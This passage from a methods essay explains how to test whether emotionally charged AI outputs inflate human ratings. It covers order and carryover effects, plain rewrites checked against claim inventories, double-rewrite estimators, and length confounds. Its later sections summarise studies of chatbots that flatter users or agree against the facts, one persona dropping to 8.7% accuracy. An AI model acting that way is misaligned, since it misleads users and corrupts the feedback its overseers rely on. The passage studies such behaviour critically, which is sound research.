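Researchers who study causal pathways have not agreed on how to solve this problem. *Survey Design, Order Effects, and Causal Mediation Analysis* (2021) replicates earlier work and shows that the order of the questions can change conclusions about the pathway, even when the total effect is similar in both orders. A researcher could therefore estimate the 6.8 points correctly and still divide them wrongly. The article recommends randomizing the order in most cases.

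For the contract, some raters would report how much urgency they feel before scoring the recommendation, and others afterwards. If both orders lead to the same conclusion, she can be more confident in it. If not, she knows that the conclusion depends on when she asked, which she couldn't have learned from one order.

She should also include a group of raters who aren't asked how urgent they feel, with half of them reading each version. Suppose that reporting their urgency makes raters discount half of it, so that each point of urgency adds 2 points to the verdict instead of 4. The gap between versions would then be 1.2 × 2 + 2 = 4.4 points among raters who report first. Among raters who aren't asked, it would still be 1.2 × 4 + 2 = 6.8 points, and this figure applies to ordinary rating work.

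Detecting that 2.4-point difference between the gaps would again take about 2,180 raters per version in each group. With only a few hundred raters in total, finding no significant difference is very weak evidence that the question did no harm. The unasked group is mainly useful for estimating the total effect without interference from the question, and 136 raters per version are enough for that.

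If each rater judges only one output, the raters who report their feelings after the verdict can serve as the unasked group, because nobody had mentioned feelings when they gave their scores. If raters judge several outputs, a separate unasked group is essential, because after the first question raters know another is coming. Researchers can also ask the unasked group a neutral question, as Kassam and Mendes did, to check whether the pause alone makes a difference. But a pause can let a feeling fade, so at least some raters should go straight from the text to the verdict.

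### When one rater reads two outputs

Many raters compare two outputs, and their feelings about the first may linger while they read the second. A single report at the end can't show which output caused the feeling. Asking raters to report after each output is better, but the second report may still include feelings caused by the first output.

Suppose each rater reads both versions of the contract review, in random order, and reports her urgency after each. Suppose also that the charged version adds 1.2 points of urgency, half of which lasts into the next text, and that nothing carries over from the plain version. The first reports differ between versions by the correct 1.2 points. In the second reports, raters who read the plain version still have 0.6 points of urgency left from the charged one, so the difference is only 0.6. The two differences average 0.9. At 4 points of verdict per point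 of urgency, the researcher would estimate an indirect effect of 3.6 points instead of 4.8.

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, derive the general rule:

average of the two differences = true effect + ½ × carryover gap

The carryover gap is what the plain version adds to the next report minus what the charged version adds to it, here 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. Carryover doesn't bias the estimate if it is equal in both orders, as it might be if reading anything first made people a little tired. The gap can also be positive, for example if the plain version seems especially calm after the charged one, and the researcher would then overestimate the effect. More raters wouldn't correct the bias in either direction, because they would only make the wrong number more precise.

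Liu and Zhang show that testing for carryover, then averaging the two reports only if the test finds none, works badly. In a survey experiment with 453 people that they reanalyze, the carryover gap would have to be 1.71 times as large as the main effect to be equally likely to be detected. When they simulated the test-first procedure with that study's characteristics, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect as little as 43% of the time.

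The simplest remedy is to give each rater only one output. This removes carryover and keeps raters from comparing the two versions and working out what the researcher changed. However, it makes the estimates less precise. In the same survey experiment, using both answers from each person cut the standard error from 0.070 to 0.033. Matching that with one answer per person would have taken more than four times as many people.

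Showing each rater only one output doesn't work, however, if the verdict is a choice between two. The researcher can instead randomize the order, ask raters how they feel after each output, and estimate the size of the effect from the first reports, which no earlier output could have influenced. She can add the second reports if she also states how large a carryover gap would overturn her conclusion. In eight papers that Liu and Zhang checked, the estimated gap averaged about 0.35 times the effect, and it would have had to be about 1.17 times the effect to make the result nonsignificant. Carryover will therefore often leave the direction of an effect unchanged, but the researcher needs to know the effect's size to divide up the 6.8 points.

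Asking raters how they feel can also affect their later judgments. In the punishment game, people stayed harsher after the researchers had stopped asking about feelings, and reporting feelings after the first output might affect how a rater reads the second. Some pairs should therefore go to raters who choose without reporting their feelings.

### Good answers please people too

Even a well-measured change in feeling doesn't show that an output swayed its raters improperly. People also like answers that help them.

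Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding dynamic emotional valence in GenAI interactions*, recorded 46 undergraduates using AI systems for an academic writing task. The recordings produced 886 sequences, each linking a student's emotional state before an AI response, the quality of the response and the student's emotional state afterwards. Software classified the emotional states as positive, neutral or negative. Three experts graded the quality of the responses as high, medium or low, using criteria such as relevance and reliability.

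Among less emotionally stable students who were in a neutral state, 88% turned positive after a high-quality response and 88% turned negative after a low-quality one. More stable students usually stayed neutral after a low-quality response (78%), but were about as likely as their less stable classmates to turn positive after a high-quality one.

The true link is probably weaker than these figures suggest. The software inferred the students' feelings from the prompts they typed and from later interviews, in which they watched a recording of the session and described how they had felt at each step. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that students who finished the task successfully may have remembered the earlier stages too fondly, and that a student's mood may have affected the quality of the prompts and so of the responses. Also, people type corrections after a bad answer, and the software may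 classify these as negative whether or not the person is upset. In one published example of a negative prompt, a student tells the AI not to use machine learning because the research isn't about prediction. The student could have been irritated or just giving an instruction.

Still, useful answers probably please people, so a company that marked down every output its raters enjoyed would mark down many of its best ones. In the contract example, the researcher can attribute the 1.2-point rise in urgency to the wording only because both versions have the same substance. Even then, the rise may not have affected the scores.

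Finding no change in the feeling can be more informative. If the charged wording leaves urgency almost unchanged, with a narrow confidence interval, then extra urgency can't explain much of the gap in verdicts, although an unmeasured feeling still might.

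## Writing a plain version that keeps the substance

The two versions of the contract review have the same substance by assumption. With a real output, somebody has to write the plain version and could change the substance by mistake. If an editor deletes a reason along with the exclamation marks, raters may score the plain version lower because its argument is weaker, and the researcher will mistake the difference for an effect of emotional wording.

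It is safest to start by listing every claim, reason, number, caveat and recommendation in the original output, each on a separate line. The editor then marks the words that raise feeling but add nothing to the list, and rewrites the text without them. She checks the new text against the list for anything missing or added, since an added claim does as much damage as a missing one. The list also includes mistakes. If the AI gave the wrong closing date, the plain version has to give the same wrong date, or raters may rate it higher for being right.

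### Three sentences from the contract review

The first row below is the pair from the example. The other two rows show sentences the assistant might have written elsewhere in the review.

| Charged wording | Inventory | Plain wording |
|---|---|---|
| The clock is ticking! The offer closes on 30 June, and then the door slams shut. | The offer closes on 30 June. | The offer closes on 30 June. |
| Don't let this price slip away: at 4% below last year's, it's a steal! | The client should accept the price. It is 4% below last year's. It is very good. | Accept the price, which is very good at 4% below last year's. |
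| Hurry! Get your lawyer's changes in by 20 June or you're sunk, because the other side needs ten days to approve them. | The client should send changes by 20 June. Approval takes ten days. Later changes will miss the closing date. | Send your lawyer's changes by 20 June. The other side needs ten days to approve them, so later changes will miss the closing date. |

Some readers might take "slams shut" in the first sentence to mean that the seller will refuse an extension, though the example assumes they don't. With a real output, the editor can show a few people one version each and ask whether the client could still sign in July. If the two groups answer differently, the versions differ in substance, and the plain one needs words such as "with no extension".

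In the second sentence, "a steal" is emotional, but it also expresses the assistant's opinion that the price is very good. A rater scoring the advice is supposed to judge that opinion, so the plain version has to keep it but use calmer words.

The urgency in the third sentence is itself information. A client who waits until 25 June will lose the chance to change the contract, and the plain version has to make that clear. It will probably make readers feel somewhat hurried, as it should. The editor is trying to bring urgency down to what the facts would cause by themselves, which may be well above zero. (Whether the facts would also justify the dramatic version is a separate question.)

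### Checking the rewrite

Editors tend to see what they meant to write, so someone else should check the plain version. One good method is to give each version to a different person, have each write an inventory from scratch, and compare the two lists. The differences show where to look, though some will come from the checkers rather than the texts.

Software can do part of this work. *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (2026) describes a system that makes sensational text milder. It prompts GPT-4.1-mini to lower the emotional intensity, keep all facts, names and numbers, and stay within 20% of the original length. These instructions are worth borrowing. The developers also measured how often the rewrites contradicted the originals, but that check won't catch a caveat that was left out. In one of its two modes, the system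 also adds a sentence of background to help people read calmly. That may suit consumers, but it would spoil a plain version by adding information.

The researcher then needs to check whether the rewrite lowered the feeling. She should ask separate readers how each version makes them feel, so that the questions can't affect verdicts in the main study. For the contract, about 25 readers per version are enough. If urgency has barely fallen, she should revise the plain version before paying for any verdicts.

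The same readers can also rate qualities that should not have changed, such as clarity and completeness. However, 25 readers per version are too few to show that two texts are equally clear. If clarity ratings vary as much as urgency ratings do, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is the estimate plus or minus about 0.8 points on the nine-point scale, so a test this small can reliably detect only large unintended changes.

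### Human editors, language models and added emotion

A human editor is slow, but can make small changes and leave the rest alone. Language models are worse at this. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had revised their essay after expert feedback. The researchers gave three language models the first drafts and the same feedback, then compared the models' revisions with the students'.

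The students' revisions changed the meaning less and in more varied directions than the models' revisions, which moved the essays a long way in a shared direction even when the models were told to make only minimal edits or correct grammar. The models also roughly doubled the amount of both positive and negative emotional language, whereas a plain version needs less. Some of the shift may have come from the feedback, which invited changes to the argument, and nobody had told the models to make the essays calmer. Still, one example shows the risk of skipping the inventory. A student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America was not ready for them. A model told to correct grammar deleted "perhaps" and wrote that the *drawbacks* did not outweigh the *benefits*, which contradicted the conclusion.

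Model rewrites also change the register. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that they contain fewer contractions, less first-person language, and longer, more varied words than the originals. In one example, a heartbroken writer's "I'm absolutely broken" became "I am absolutely broken". The content is the same, but the sentence is stiffer, and a rater could react to that.

A researcher could also add emotion to a neutral output, which seems easier than removing it. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, studied *reward models*, which learn to predict raters' preferences. To find out what a reward model was rewarding, they had GPT-5-mini add a feature to one answer or remove it from another, and checked whether the score moved as expected. In a side test with 50 pairs of answers, two language models graded the edits from 1 to 10, where a high grade meant that the edit had changed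 the intended feature and little else.

| Grader | Rewriting method | Adding a feature | Removing a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Direct | 9.38 | 7.97 |
| GPT-5-mini | Evidence-guided | 9.60 | 9.32 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Direct | 9.44 | 8.43 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Evidence-guided | 9.49 | 9.19 |

Direct rewriting just tells the model what to add or remove. In He and colleagues' evidence-guided method, a language model first picks out the exact words that show the feature, and the rewriter focuses on those. This raised the grade for removing features by 1.35 points with one grader and 0.76 with the other, and nearly closed the gap between removing and adding. The method also discards features that aren't clearly present in one answer and weaker or absent in the other, so some of the improvement may come from skipping hard cases. GPT-5-mini was grading its own edits, though the other grader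 found the same pattern. The published examples concern features such as answering directly, not emotion, so the numbers may not apply to emotional language. Still, marking the emotional words before rewriting, as the inventory method requires, looks like a good idea for language models as well as people.

Even a small edit with a high grade can change the substance. In one of He and colleagues' examples, a muddled answer suggested both that cattle have wings and that they can't naturally fly. To make it more direct, the rewriter put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the front, and the reward model's score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. But the edit also added a clear, correct statement, which could explain the rise just as well as the added directness.

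Another drawback of adding emotion to neutral outputs is that it doesn't test the outputs in question. A company that suspects its AI's dramatic outputs of swaying raters wants to know what happens when the drama is removed from them. Adding drama to calm outputs could have a larger or smaller effect, since calm outputs may be about different subjects and an editor's drama may not resemble the AI's. This method is a reasonable way to study emotional wording in general. The inventory is still necessary with this method, because additions can push out substance. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates flattery with two versions of a sentence about the health benefits of exercise. The neutral version appeals to research, but the flattering one drops the research and praises the user's question as insightful.

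### Rewriting twice

Even if the plain version keeps everything in the inventory and is less urgent, it will still differ from the original in other ways because someone has rewritten it. It may have fewer typos, more formal words or a different rhythm. This *rewriting artefact* is an example of a general problem in experiments on text, where features tend to occur together. In *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text*, Tierney, Katta and colleagues (2025) give the example of angry reviews, which use profane language. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) show in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* that simple comparisons of texts can be badly biased for this reason.

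Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, propose an ingenious remedy, which is to rewrite the text a second time. They developed the method, whose name stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators, to measure how reward models respond to a feature. For a charged output, it works like this:

1. Have a language model rewrite the output as a plain version.
2. Have it rewrite the plain version to be charged again.
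3. Score both rewrites, and subtract the score of the first from the score of the second.

Averaged over many outputs, this difference is the estimate:

effect = average of [score(recharged rewrite) − score(plain rewrite)]

The formula uses the scores of the two rewritten texts, not the score of the original. Any effect the rewriter has on every text should therefore change both scores equally and cancel out.

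Reber and colleagues tested this on whether a film review starts with a vowel, which shouldn't affect its score. They added typos to the reviews that did and had GPT-4o rewrite them to start with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typos, without being asked. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, and comparing those two scores would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. The review still scored −5.6 after a second rewrite made it start with a vowel again, so comparing the two rewrites gave the correct estimate of zero. Across all the reviews, the single-rewrite estimate got worse as the researchers added more typos, while RATE's double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

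In the contract example, suppose the rewriter also tidies the grammar, which adds 1.5 points to the verdict. If we count the score of a plain version with the original grammar as zero, the original charged text scores 6.8 and the tidied plain version scores 1.5, so comparing them gives only 5.3. The recharged version has both the charged language and the tidied grammar, so it scores 8.3, and subtracting 1.5 gives the correct 6.8.

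Reber and colleagues prove that the errors cancel on average under two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. If the rewriter added a cliché that lowered the score by 1 point whenever it made a text dramatic, the recharged version would score 7.3 and the estimate would fall to 5.8. The grades in *RewardExplainer* raise some concern about this assumption, since direct rewriting removed features less cleanly than it added them. But a low grade could mean that some of the feature remained or that something else changed, and only the second would violate the assumption.

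The second assumption is that the unintended changes add the same amount to the score whether or not the feature is present. If tidy grammar added 1.5 points in a calm text but only 0.5 in a dramatic one, the estimate would again be 5.8.

RATE also treats a feature as either present or absent, whereas urgency comes in degrees. If the recharged version raised urgency by 0.9 points instead of 1.2, the effect through urgency would be 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 points, and the total would be 5.6 even with perfect cancellation. The readers who check the plain version should therefore check the recharged one too. Reliably detecting a 0.3-point shortfall would take 2 × 7.84 × (1.5 ÷ 0.3)² = 392 readers per version, so in practice the researcher will have to report the measured urgency and accept some uncertainty.

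### From reward models to human raters

Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have 25,000 film reviews rewritten twice, and a reward model can score thousands of texts in minutes. Human ratings are more expensive. The researcher will probably want them for the original as well as the two rewrites, which at 136 raters per version means 408 raters, compared with 272 for the rewrites alone.

She should keep the original because it is the only version the AI wrote. If it scores about the same as the recharged version, she can be more confident that the rewriting did little harm. This check is weak because detecting an artefact of 1.5 points would take about 2,790 raters per version. But RATE can correct for an artefact without detecting it.

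People also read a text as a whole, which makes the second assumption less plausible. In one of Reber and colleagues' examples, a reviewer says that he kindly gave a film a 2 instead of a 1 because it was the worst he had seen. The positive rewrite calls the film the best but keeps the 2. A human reader would notice the contradiction and might distrust the rest of the review. The example also shows why a plain version should change the tone of an opinion without changing the opinion itself.

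Bharadwaj and colleagues have already used RATE's rewrites to make pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as flattery or jargon. They collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature. With 100 majority verdicts, the margin of error on a preference near 50% is about 10 percentage points, so small effects would go undetected. Their raters also saw both versions, so they may have noticed what differed and corrected for it. This is less likely if each rater reads only one version.

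### A paraphrase that keeps the emotion

A simpler control needs no second rewrite. The same editor or language model that writes the plain version also paraphrases the original while keeping the emotion, such as "Time is running out! The offer closes on 30 June, and after that the door bangs shut." The researcher then compares the paraphrase with the plain version. If rewriting adds 1.5 points to both, the paraphrase scores 8.3 and the plain version 1.5, so the difference is 6.8, as with RATE.

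The paraphrase keeps the original emotion, so nobody has to recreate it. But if the rewriter drops a caveat from the plain version, the paraphrase will still contain it, and the comparison will be unfair. RATE makes the emotional version by rewriting the plain one, so a caveat lost in the first rewrite is normally missing from both. The paraphrase is probably the better choice for a study with human editors and a careful inventory, since such losses should be rare. RATE is safer for thousands of machine rewrites that nobody will read.

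The paraphrase has to be a substantial rewrite. If the editor changes two words of the original but half the words of the plain version, the two texts won't share an editing artefact. Counting the changed words in each is a crude but useful check.

### Length and format

Dramatic wording makes answers longer, and people tend to give longer answers higher scores. In the contract example, the charged sentence has 16 words and the plain one has 6. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100. It compares answers to the same request, controlling for the model that wrote each answer, the answer's position on the screen and other measured features of the text. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.56 points higher on average,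 the strongest association of any feature measured. That difference is more than four fifths of the 6.8-point gap in the contract example.

Some of the 5.56 points surely reflects content, because longer answers usually say more. People also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative. When they rated two answers from the same model later in a conversation, the association shrank to 1.84 points. Reber and colleagues also found that reward models appeared to favor longer answers much less when measured with RATE than when long and short answers were simply compared. So the researcher should make the answers similar in length rather than subtract 5.56 points, or any other figure from this analysis, as a correction.

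A plain version takes more work to write when the output is short. The median answer in PRISM has 57 words, so cutting 10 would make it about 18% shorter. The same cut would shorten a 400-word contract review by only 2.5%, which hardly matters.

Where the difference is large, the editor can lengthen the plain version without adding facts, as in "The date on which the offer closes is 30 June, so it is open until then." This also has 16 words, but raters may mark it down for being clumsy. Language models tend to pad with new content instead. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate wordiness with a longer version of a sentence about exercise. The longer version adds a recommendation of at least 30 minutes a day and weakens "improves" to "may experience", and the editor would catch both changes with an inventory.

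With enough raters, the researcher can test both a short and a padded plain version. The short one shows how scores would change if the AI left out the drama, while the padded one comes closer to isolating the effect of the emotion. If both score well below the original, length probably doesn't explain the difference.

Format is easier to match, and the two versions should have the same headings, lists, bold type and order of points. Chen and colleagues found that lists and headings were associated with 1.93 more points per standard deviation, so an editor who adds bullet points to tidy the plain version could easily hide part of the effect she wants to measure. But she should remove exclamation marks and capitals used for emphasis, because they are part of the emotional wording.

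### Many pairs of texts

Even if an editor works carefully, a single pair of texts may differ in some way that nobody noticed. Recruiting more raters won't help, because they will all read the same two texts. In *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, Fong and Grimmer (2023) reviewed 29 published political science survey experiments that used text. About two thirds risked confusing the feature of interest with another one, and nearly all used only one text per condition. Fong and Grimmer recommend writing many versions.

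Their own experiment tested whether Americans would be more willing to help protesters in Hong Kong if they learned of earlier US commitments to the territory. They wrote 100 versions of the statement about those commitments and mixed them at random with other arguments. Mentioning the commitments raised support by 5.23 points on a 0-to-100 scale, and by 2.68 points when they repeated the experiment.

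Many of the statements also mentioned dates around 1990, which might have affected readers by themselves. Because only some of the texts mentioned dates, Fong and Grimmer could record afterward which ones did and adjust for it. With one text per condition, they would have needed a new experiment. After the adjustment, the estimates fell only slightly, to 4.74 and 2.54 points.

The contract study could use the same approach without more raters. The researcher could take 34 different outputs and show each version to four people, which requires 136 raters per version, the same number as when she used a single pair of texts. Her estimate will apply to the AI's outputs more generally, and a single flawed edit can't invalidate it, but it will be somewhat less precise if the wording matters more for some outputs than for others.

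Fong and Grimmer also warn against adjusting for features that result from the one under study. In the contract example, a researcher who adjusted for how confident each text sounds would remove the 2 points of direct effect, which are part of the wording's total effect.

This kind of adjustment works only for features that someone has thought of. Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, offer a way to adjust for the others. They have an open language model repeat each text exactly and record the numbers it computes internally as it does so, which contain a great deal of information about the text. A second network then learns a shorter summary of these numbers that predicts people's ratings apart from the feature of interest, and the researchers adjust for that summary.

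Imai and Nakamura tried this on 5,291 ratings of politicians' biographies and estimated that a military background raised a candidate's rating by 4.85 points out of 100 (95% confidence interval: 1.90 to 8.58). Two older methods gave estimates of −4.28 and +45.71 on the same data. The true effect is unknown, but an increase of 45.71 points is hard to believe.

The method works only if the feature of interest can change while everything else that affects the ratings stays the same. When Imai and Nakamura simulated data in which the feature overlapped heavily with others, their method failed, as did the other methods they tested. A military career is fairly easy to add to or remove from a biography, but urgency is harder to separate from confidence or emphasis because the same words often express all of them. One test they suggest is to have a person or a language model alter only the feature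 of interest, collect ratings of the altered texts, and see whether the estimate stays the same. For emotional wording, that test requires writing plain versions, so the method can supplement careful rewriting but can't replace it.

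## What comparisons of charged and plain texts have found

Researchers have compared more and less emotional versions of political speeches, textbook fallacies and chatbot replies. Emotional wording barely affected some judgments and clearly affected others. Much of this difference comes from studies asking people to judge different things, and some of it from rewrites that changed more than the emotion.

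### Emotional arguments and a third text

*Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (Chen and Eger, 2025) started with 250 pairs of arguments, 150 in English and 100 in German. Most came from parliamentary debates. The two arguments in a pair took the same side on the same topic, but only one seemed likely to stir emotion. GPT-4o then wrote a calmer version of the emotional argument and a more emotional version of the calm one.

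Chen and Eger looked at whether changing the emotion in an argument changed how a rater ranked it against another argument. The rater said which was more convincing, an emotional argument or a calm one, and in a separate comparison she judged a toned-down version of the emotional argument against the same calm one. Two further comparisons used a more emotional version of the calm argument, so each pair of arguments gave the ranking three chances to change. Five people judged every comparison. No rater compared an argument with its own rewrite. If she had, she would probably have noticed that the two versions differed in emotion, and might have answered according to her beliefs about whether emotion should count. Comparing each version with a third text makes the change harder to spot.

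The ranking stayed the same in roughly 54 to 62% of cases, depending on where the arguments came from. In political debates, more emotion helped an argument more often than it hurt, by 8 percentage points on average. On an online debate portal, it helped and hurt about equally often. In a German collection of arguments about factual claims, such as whether sharks can get cancer, more emotion hurt in 30% of cases and helped in 14%.

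A ranking is too blunt a measure to show that emotion usually doesn't matter. Suppose raters compare the contract review with a third text that is as good as the plain version on average, and their opinions of each text vary with a standard deviation of 20 points. They would prefer the plain version half the time and the charged version, which scores 6.8 points higher, about 60% of the time. If nothing else about their judgments changed, nine in ten choices would stay the same even though every rater had been swayed.

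The changes are hard to interpret too, because people don't always give the same answer twice. None of the comparisons repeated the original pair, so there is no way to tell how many rankings would have changed anyway. Every later comparison also makes the emotional argument relatively less emotional, so any change in ranking counts as emotion helping if the rater first preferred that argument, and as emotion hurting if she first preferred the calm one. Random inconsistency would therefore look like a benefit of emotion wherever raters had liked the emotional originals better, perhaps for their content. This could account for some of the 8-point difference in political debates.

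Agreement between raters was also modest. At least three of the five gave the same answer about convincingness in 78% of comparisons, compared with the 63% expected if they had picked at random among the three answers.

### What the rewrites lost

To check that GPT-4o had preserved the content, Chen and Eger had three people rate each of 50 rewrites for similarity to its original. The average was 4.5 out of 5, where 5 meant identical content in a different style and 4 meant the same claims with minor differences in content. GPT-4o still dropped some facts. The prompt only required an argument with the same stance on the same topic, in a similar style and length, and didn't require every fact to be kept.

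In the published example where emotion helped, a speech about British support for Ukrainians mentions a charity that received "millions in donations", which the calm version changes to "financial contributions". In the published example where emotion hurt, the original text includes the fact that scientists have already found cancer in sharks, which is very strong evidence that sharks can get cancer. The emotional version calls sharks majestic and misunderstood but omits that evidence. In both cases, the missing fact could explain the change in ranking as well as the emotion could, and listing the claims in each version would have revealed the omission.

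The rewrites also changed the raters' feelings by very different amounts. Chen and Eger asked the raters which argument in each comparison stirred stronger emotions in them, and converted the answers to scores from −1 to 1. Toning down the emotional arguments lowered their scores by 0.36 to 0.70 in the three sets of political debates, but by only 0.12 on the debate portal and 0.08 in the German collection of factual claims. In that last set, the supposedly emotional originals had scored lower than the calm ones even before the rewrite. An unchanged ranking after such a small change in feeling is weak evidence about whether feelings matter.

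### Fallacies in emotional language

A text's wording can also sway a rater by making her overlook a mistake, even if she doesn't like the text any better. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) tested this with 200 short, fallacious arguments from educational websites. One argument was that ferrets must make wonderful companions because more and more people keep them. Four language models made the arguments more emotional by swapping in loaded words or adding a vivid image or a personal story, which produced 800 charged versions.

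Three people read each argument. They picked the fallacy from a list of five types or answered "none", rated how convincing the argument was from 1 to 5, and chose the emotion they felt most strongly. The researchers measured how well people named the fallacy with *macro F1*, which runs from 0 to 1. For each type of fallacy,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For a given type of fallacy, precision is the share of times people were right when they chose it, and recall is the share of arguments containing it that they identified. Macro F1 is the average F1 score across the fallacy types.

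| Version | Naming the fallacy (macro F1) | Convincingness (standard deviations from average) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.563 | −0.031 |
| With an added image | 0.505 | +0.012 |
| With loaded words | 0.473 | −0.072 |
| With an added story | 0.468 | +0.096 |

Every combination of model and technique made people worse at naming the fallacy, with scores between 0.380 and 0.533, but the charged versions were only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing on average. That would be 0.8 points on the contract example's scale, and a researcher would need 9,800 raters per version to detect it reliably. The contrast was most striking for loaded words, where people named fewer fallacies correctly but found the arguments, if anything, slightly less convincing.

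An approval score can stay the same while raters get worse at finding errors. A company that compared only the scores of charged and plain outputs would miss this. To detect it, the company needs to include some outputs with known mistakes and ask raters what is wrong with them.

The flat score is limited evidence, though, because the arguments were so weak that 59% of the ratings were the lowest possible and the average was 1.67 out of 5. A story about a haunted hotel probably won't win over someone who has already dismissed the argument. Emotion might have raised the ratings more if the arguments had been better.

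Most of the loss in error detection came from people confusing one fallacy with another. They labeled about 91% of the 200 originals as fallacious and still labeled about 86% of the 800 rewrites that way, and a simple margin of error on that difference is nearly 5 points either way. A rater of AI outputs mostly needs to notice that something is wrong, which is a less academic skill than telling a false cause from a hasty generalization.

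Rewriting could also have changed an argument's reasoning and removed the original fallacy, in which case a reader who fails to name that fallacy may be right. In a preliminary test of eight models and four techniques, 11% of the sampled rewrites had lost the original reasoning. Chen, Greschner and colleagues then dropped the worst technique, vivid language, which had preserved the reasoning only 74% of the time, and kept four of the models. Almost all the sampled rewrites from the remaining combinations of model and technique passed, but the sample had only about 25 rewrites per model. Such a check can also miss small changes. One rewrite turned people who "don't like" K-pop into people who "hate" it, which is a different claim.

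### Who felt what

The same experiment also asked readers what they felt, and they rarely agreed. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.078 for the strongest emotion felt, compared with 0.303 for the fallacy. In almost half of the answers, the reader reported no emotion. Two people can honestly react differently to the same sentence, so low agreement doesn't prove that the answers were careless. But it does mean that a text labeled "frightening" may frighten only a few of its readers, and averaging over all of them will dilute any effect of fear.

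Chen, Greschner and colleagues also compared readers by the emotion they reported. Readers who felt fear were worst at naming the fallacy, with a macro F1 of 0.283, and those who felt sadness did little better, at 0.337. Those who felt nothing scored 0.437, and those who felt enjoyment scored 0.528. Fear, sadness and enjoyment were each associated with higher convincingness, by around 0.3 standard deviations. Fear may therefore raise approval by making people less critical, and enjoyment by making them more receptive while they still notice the flaw.

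I would treat this as a hypothesis.

Nobody assigned readers to feel afraid, so a reader who misses the flaw may feel afraid because she believes the argument. The comparison of fear with no emotion was also one of 21, and about one in 20 such comparisons will look significant by chance.

### Validation with and without facts

The hard part of studying flattery is separating the pleasant feeling from the agreeable content. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) did this more directly than most in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. In three experiments, 3,285 people talked with chatbots about political topics such as gun control. Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect.

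The third experiment, with 1,183 people, was designed to find out why. Some of the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots gave facts about the topic, while others only validated or disagreed (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*). This is *content ablation*, removing one kind of content to see what changes. One-sided facts drove the changes in extremity and certainty, and validation drove how much people enjoyed the conversation.

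The things that pleased people were therefore mostly not the things that changed their opinions. A company that found its users enjoyed validation couldn't infer that validation had changed their minds. Removing the praise also wouldn't have made the conversations harmless, because the selective facts would have remained. Comparing charged and plain versions also misses the effect of selective facts. If the contract review listed only the reasons to sign, both versions would contain that list, and the 6.8-point gap wouldn't include its effect.

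Enjoying a conversation is also different from judging an answer to be good, so the experiment doesn't show that validation makes people judge answers to be better. The experiment separated validation from evidence, but it didn't separate a warm manner from agreement, because a chatbot that validates someone without giving facts still tells them they are right. Across the experiments, people did judge the chatbots on bias, and they saw the sycophantic ones as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, although both kinds had instructions to lean one way.

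### Flattery for somebody else's question

When Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewrites to isolate flattery, human raters preferred the flattering answer only about half the time. Each question expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, and the researchers instructed the rewriter to validate the user's view without overdoing it.

If individual raters had preferred the flattering answer six times in ten, as they would with a shift like the one in the contract example, the majority of three raters would have preferred it about 65% of the time. That is outside the margin of error of roughly 10 points, so an effect of that size would probably have shown up. The result is real evidence against a large average effect from mild flattery of this kind.

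This result doesn't show that raters were indifferent to flattery, since some may have liked it and others disliked it. The agreement figures fit either explanation. Bharadwaj and colleagues set aside ties and split votes, then counted a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. The average was 74.1%, close to the 75% expected if three raters had chosen by tossing coins.

Raters also had to explain their choice in writing, which may have made them unusually resistant by encouraging them to find reasons they could defend. More importantly, a language model had written the questions, so the praise was for an imaginary user's opinion. A rater who loved modern art could easily find the praise irritating.

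AI evaluators reacted differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the flattering answers about 75 to 85% of the time. Chen and Eger also tested 11 language models on their arguments. Most models' rankings changed about as often as people's did, but the models were poor at predicting which arguments emotion would help or hurt. These are older models, and newer ones may do better. Still, a company can't safely assume that AI evaluators' ratings will show how a text affects human raters.

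### Personas that change tone and substance together

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini with three personas and with a baseline that had no special instructions. The objective persona put accuracy before agreement, the soft-sycophantic one was supportive but could still raise concerns, and the hard-sycophantic one agreed even when that meant contradicting the facts. When a simulated user kept defending a wrong answer, the objective persona ended up with 81.9% of answers correct, compared with 59.6% for the baseline, 44.7% for the soft-sycophantic persona and 8.7% for the hard-sycophantic one.

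In the first of two studies with people, 200 participants each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one persona. On a five-point scale, they rated the objective persona 0.78 points lower than the baseline for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. The two sycophantic personas were rated no higher than the baseline. That looks more like a penalty for the objective persona than a reward for extra flattery, although the baseline was already fairly sycophantic.

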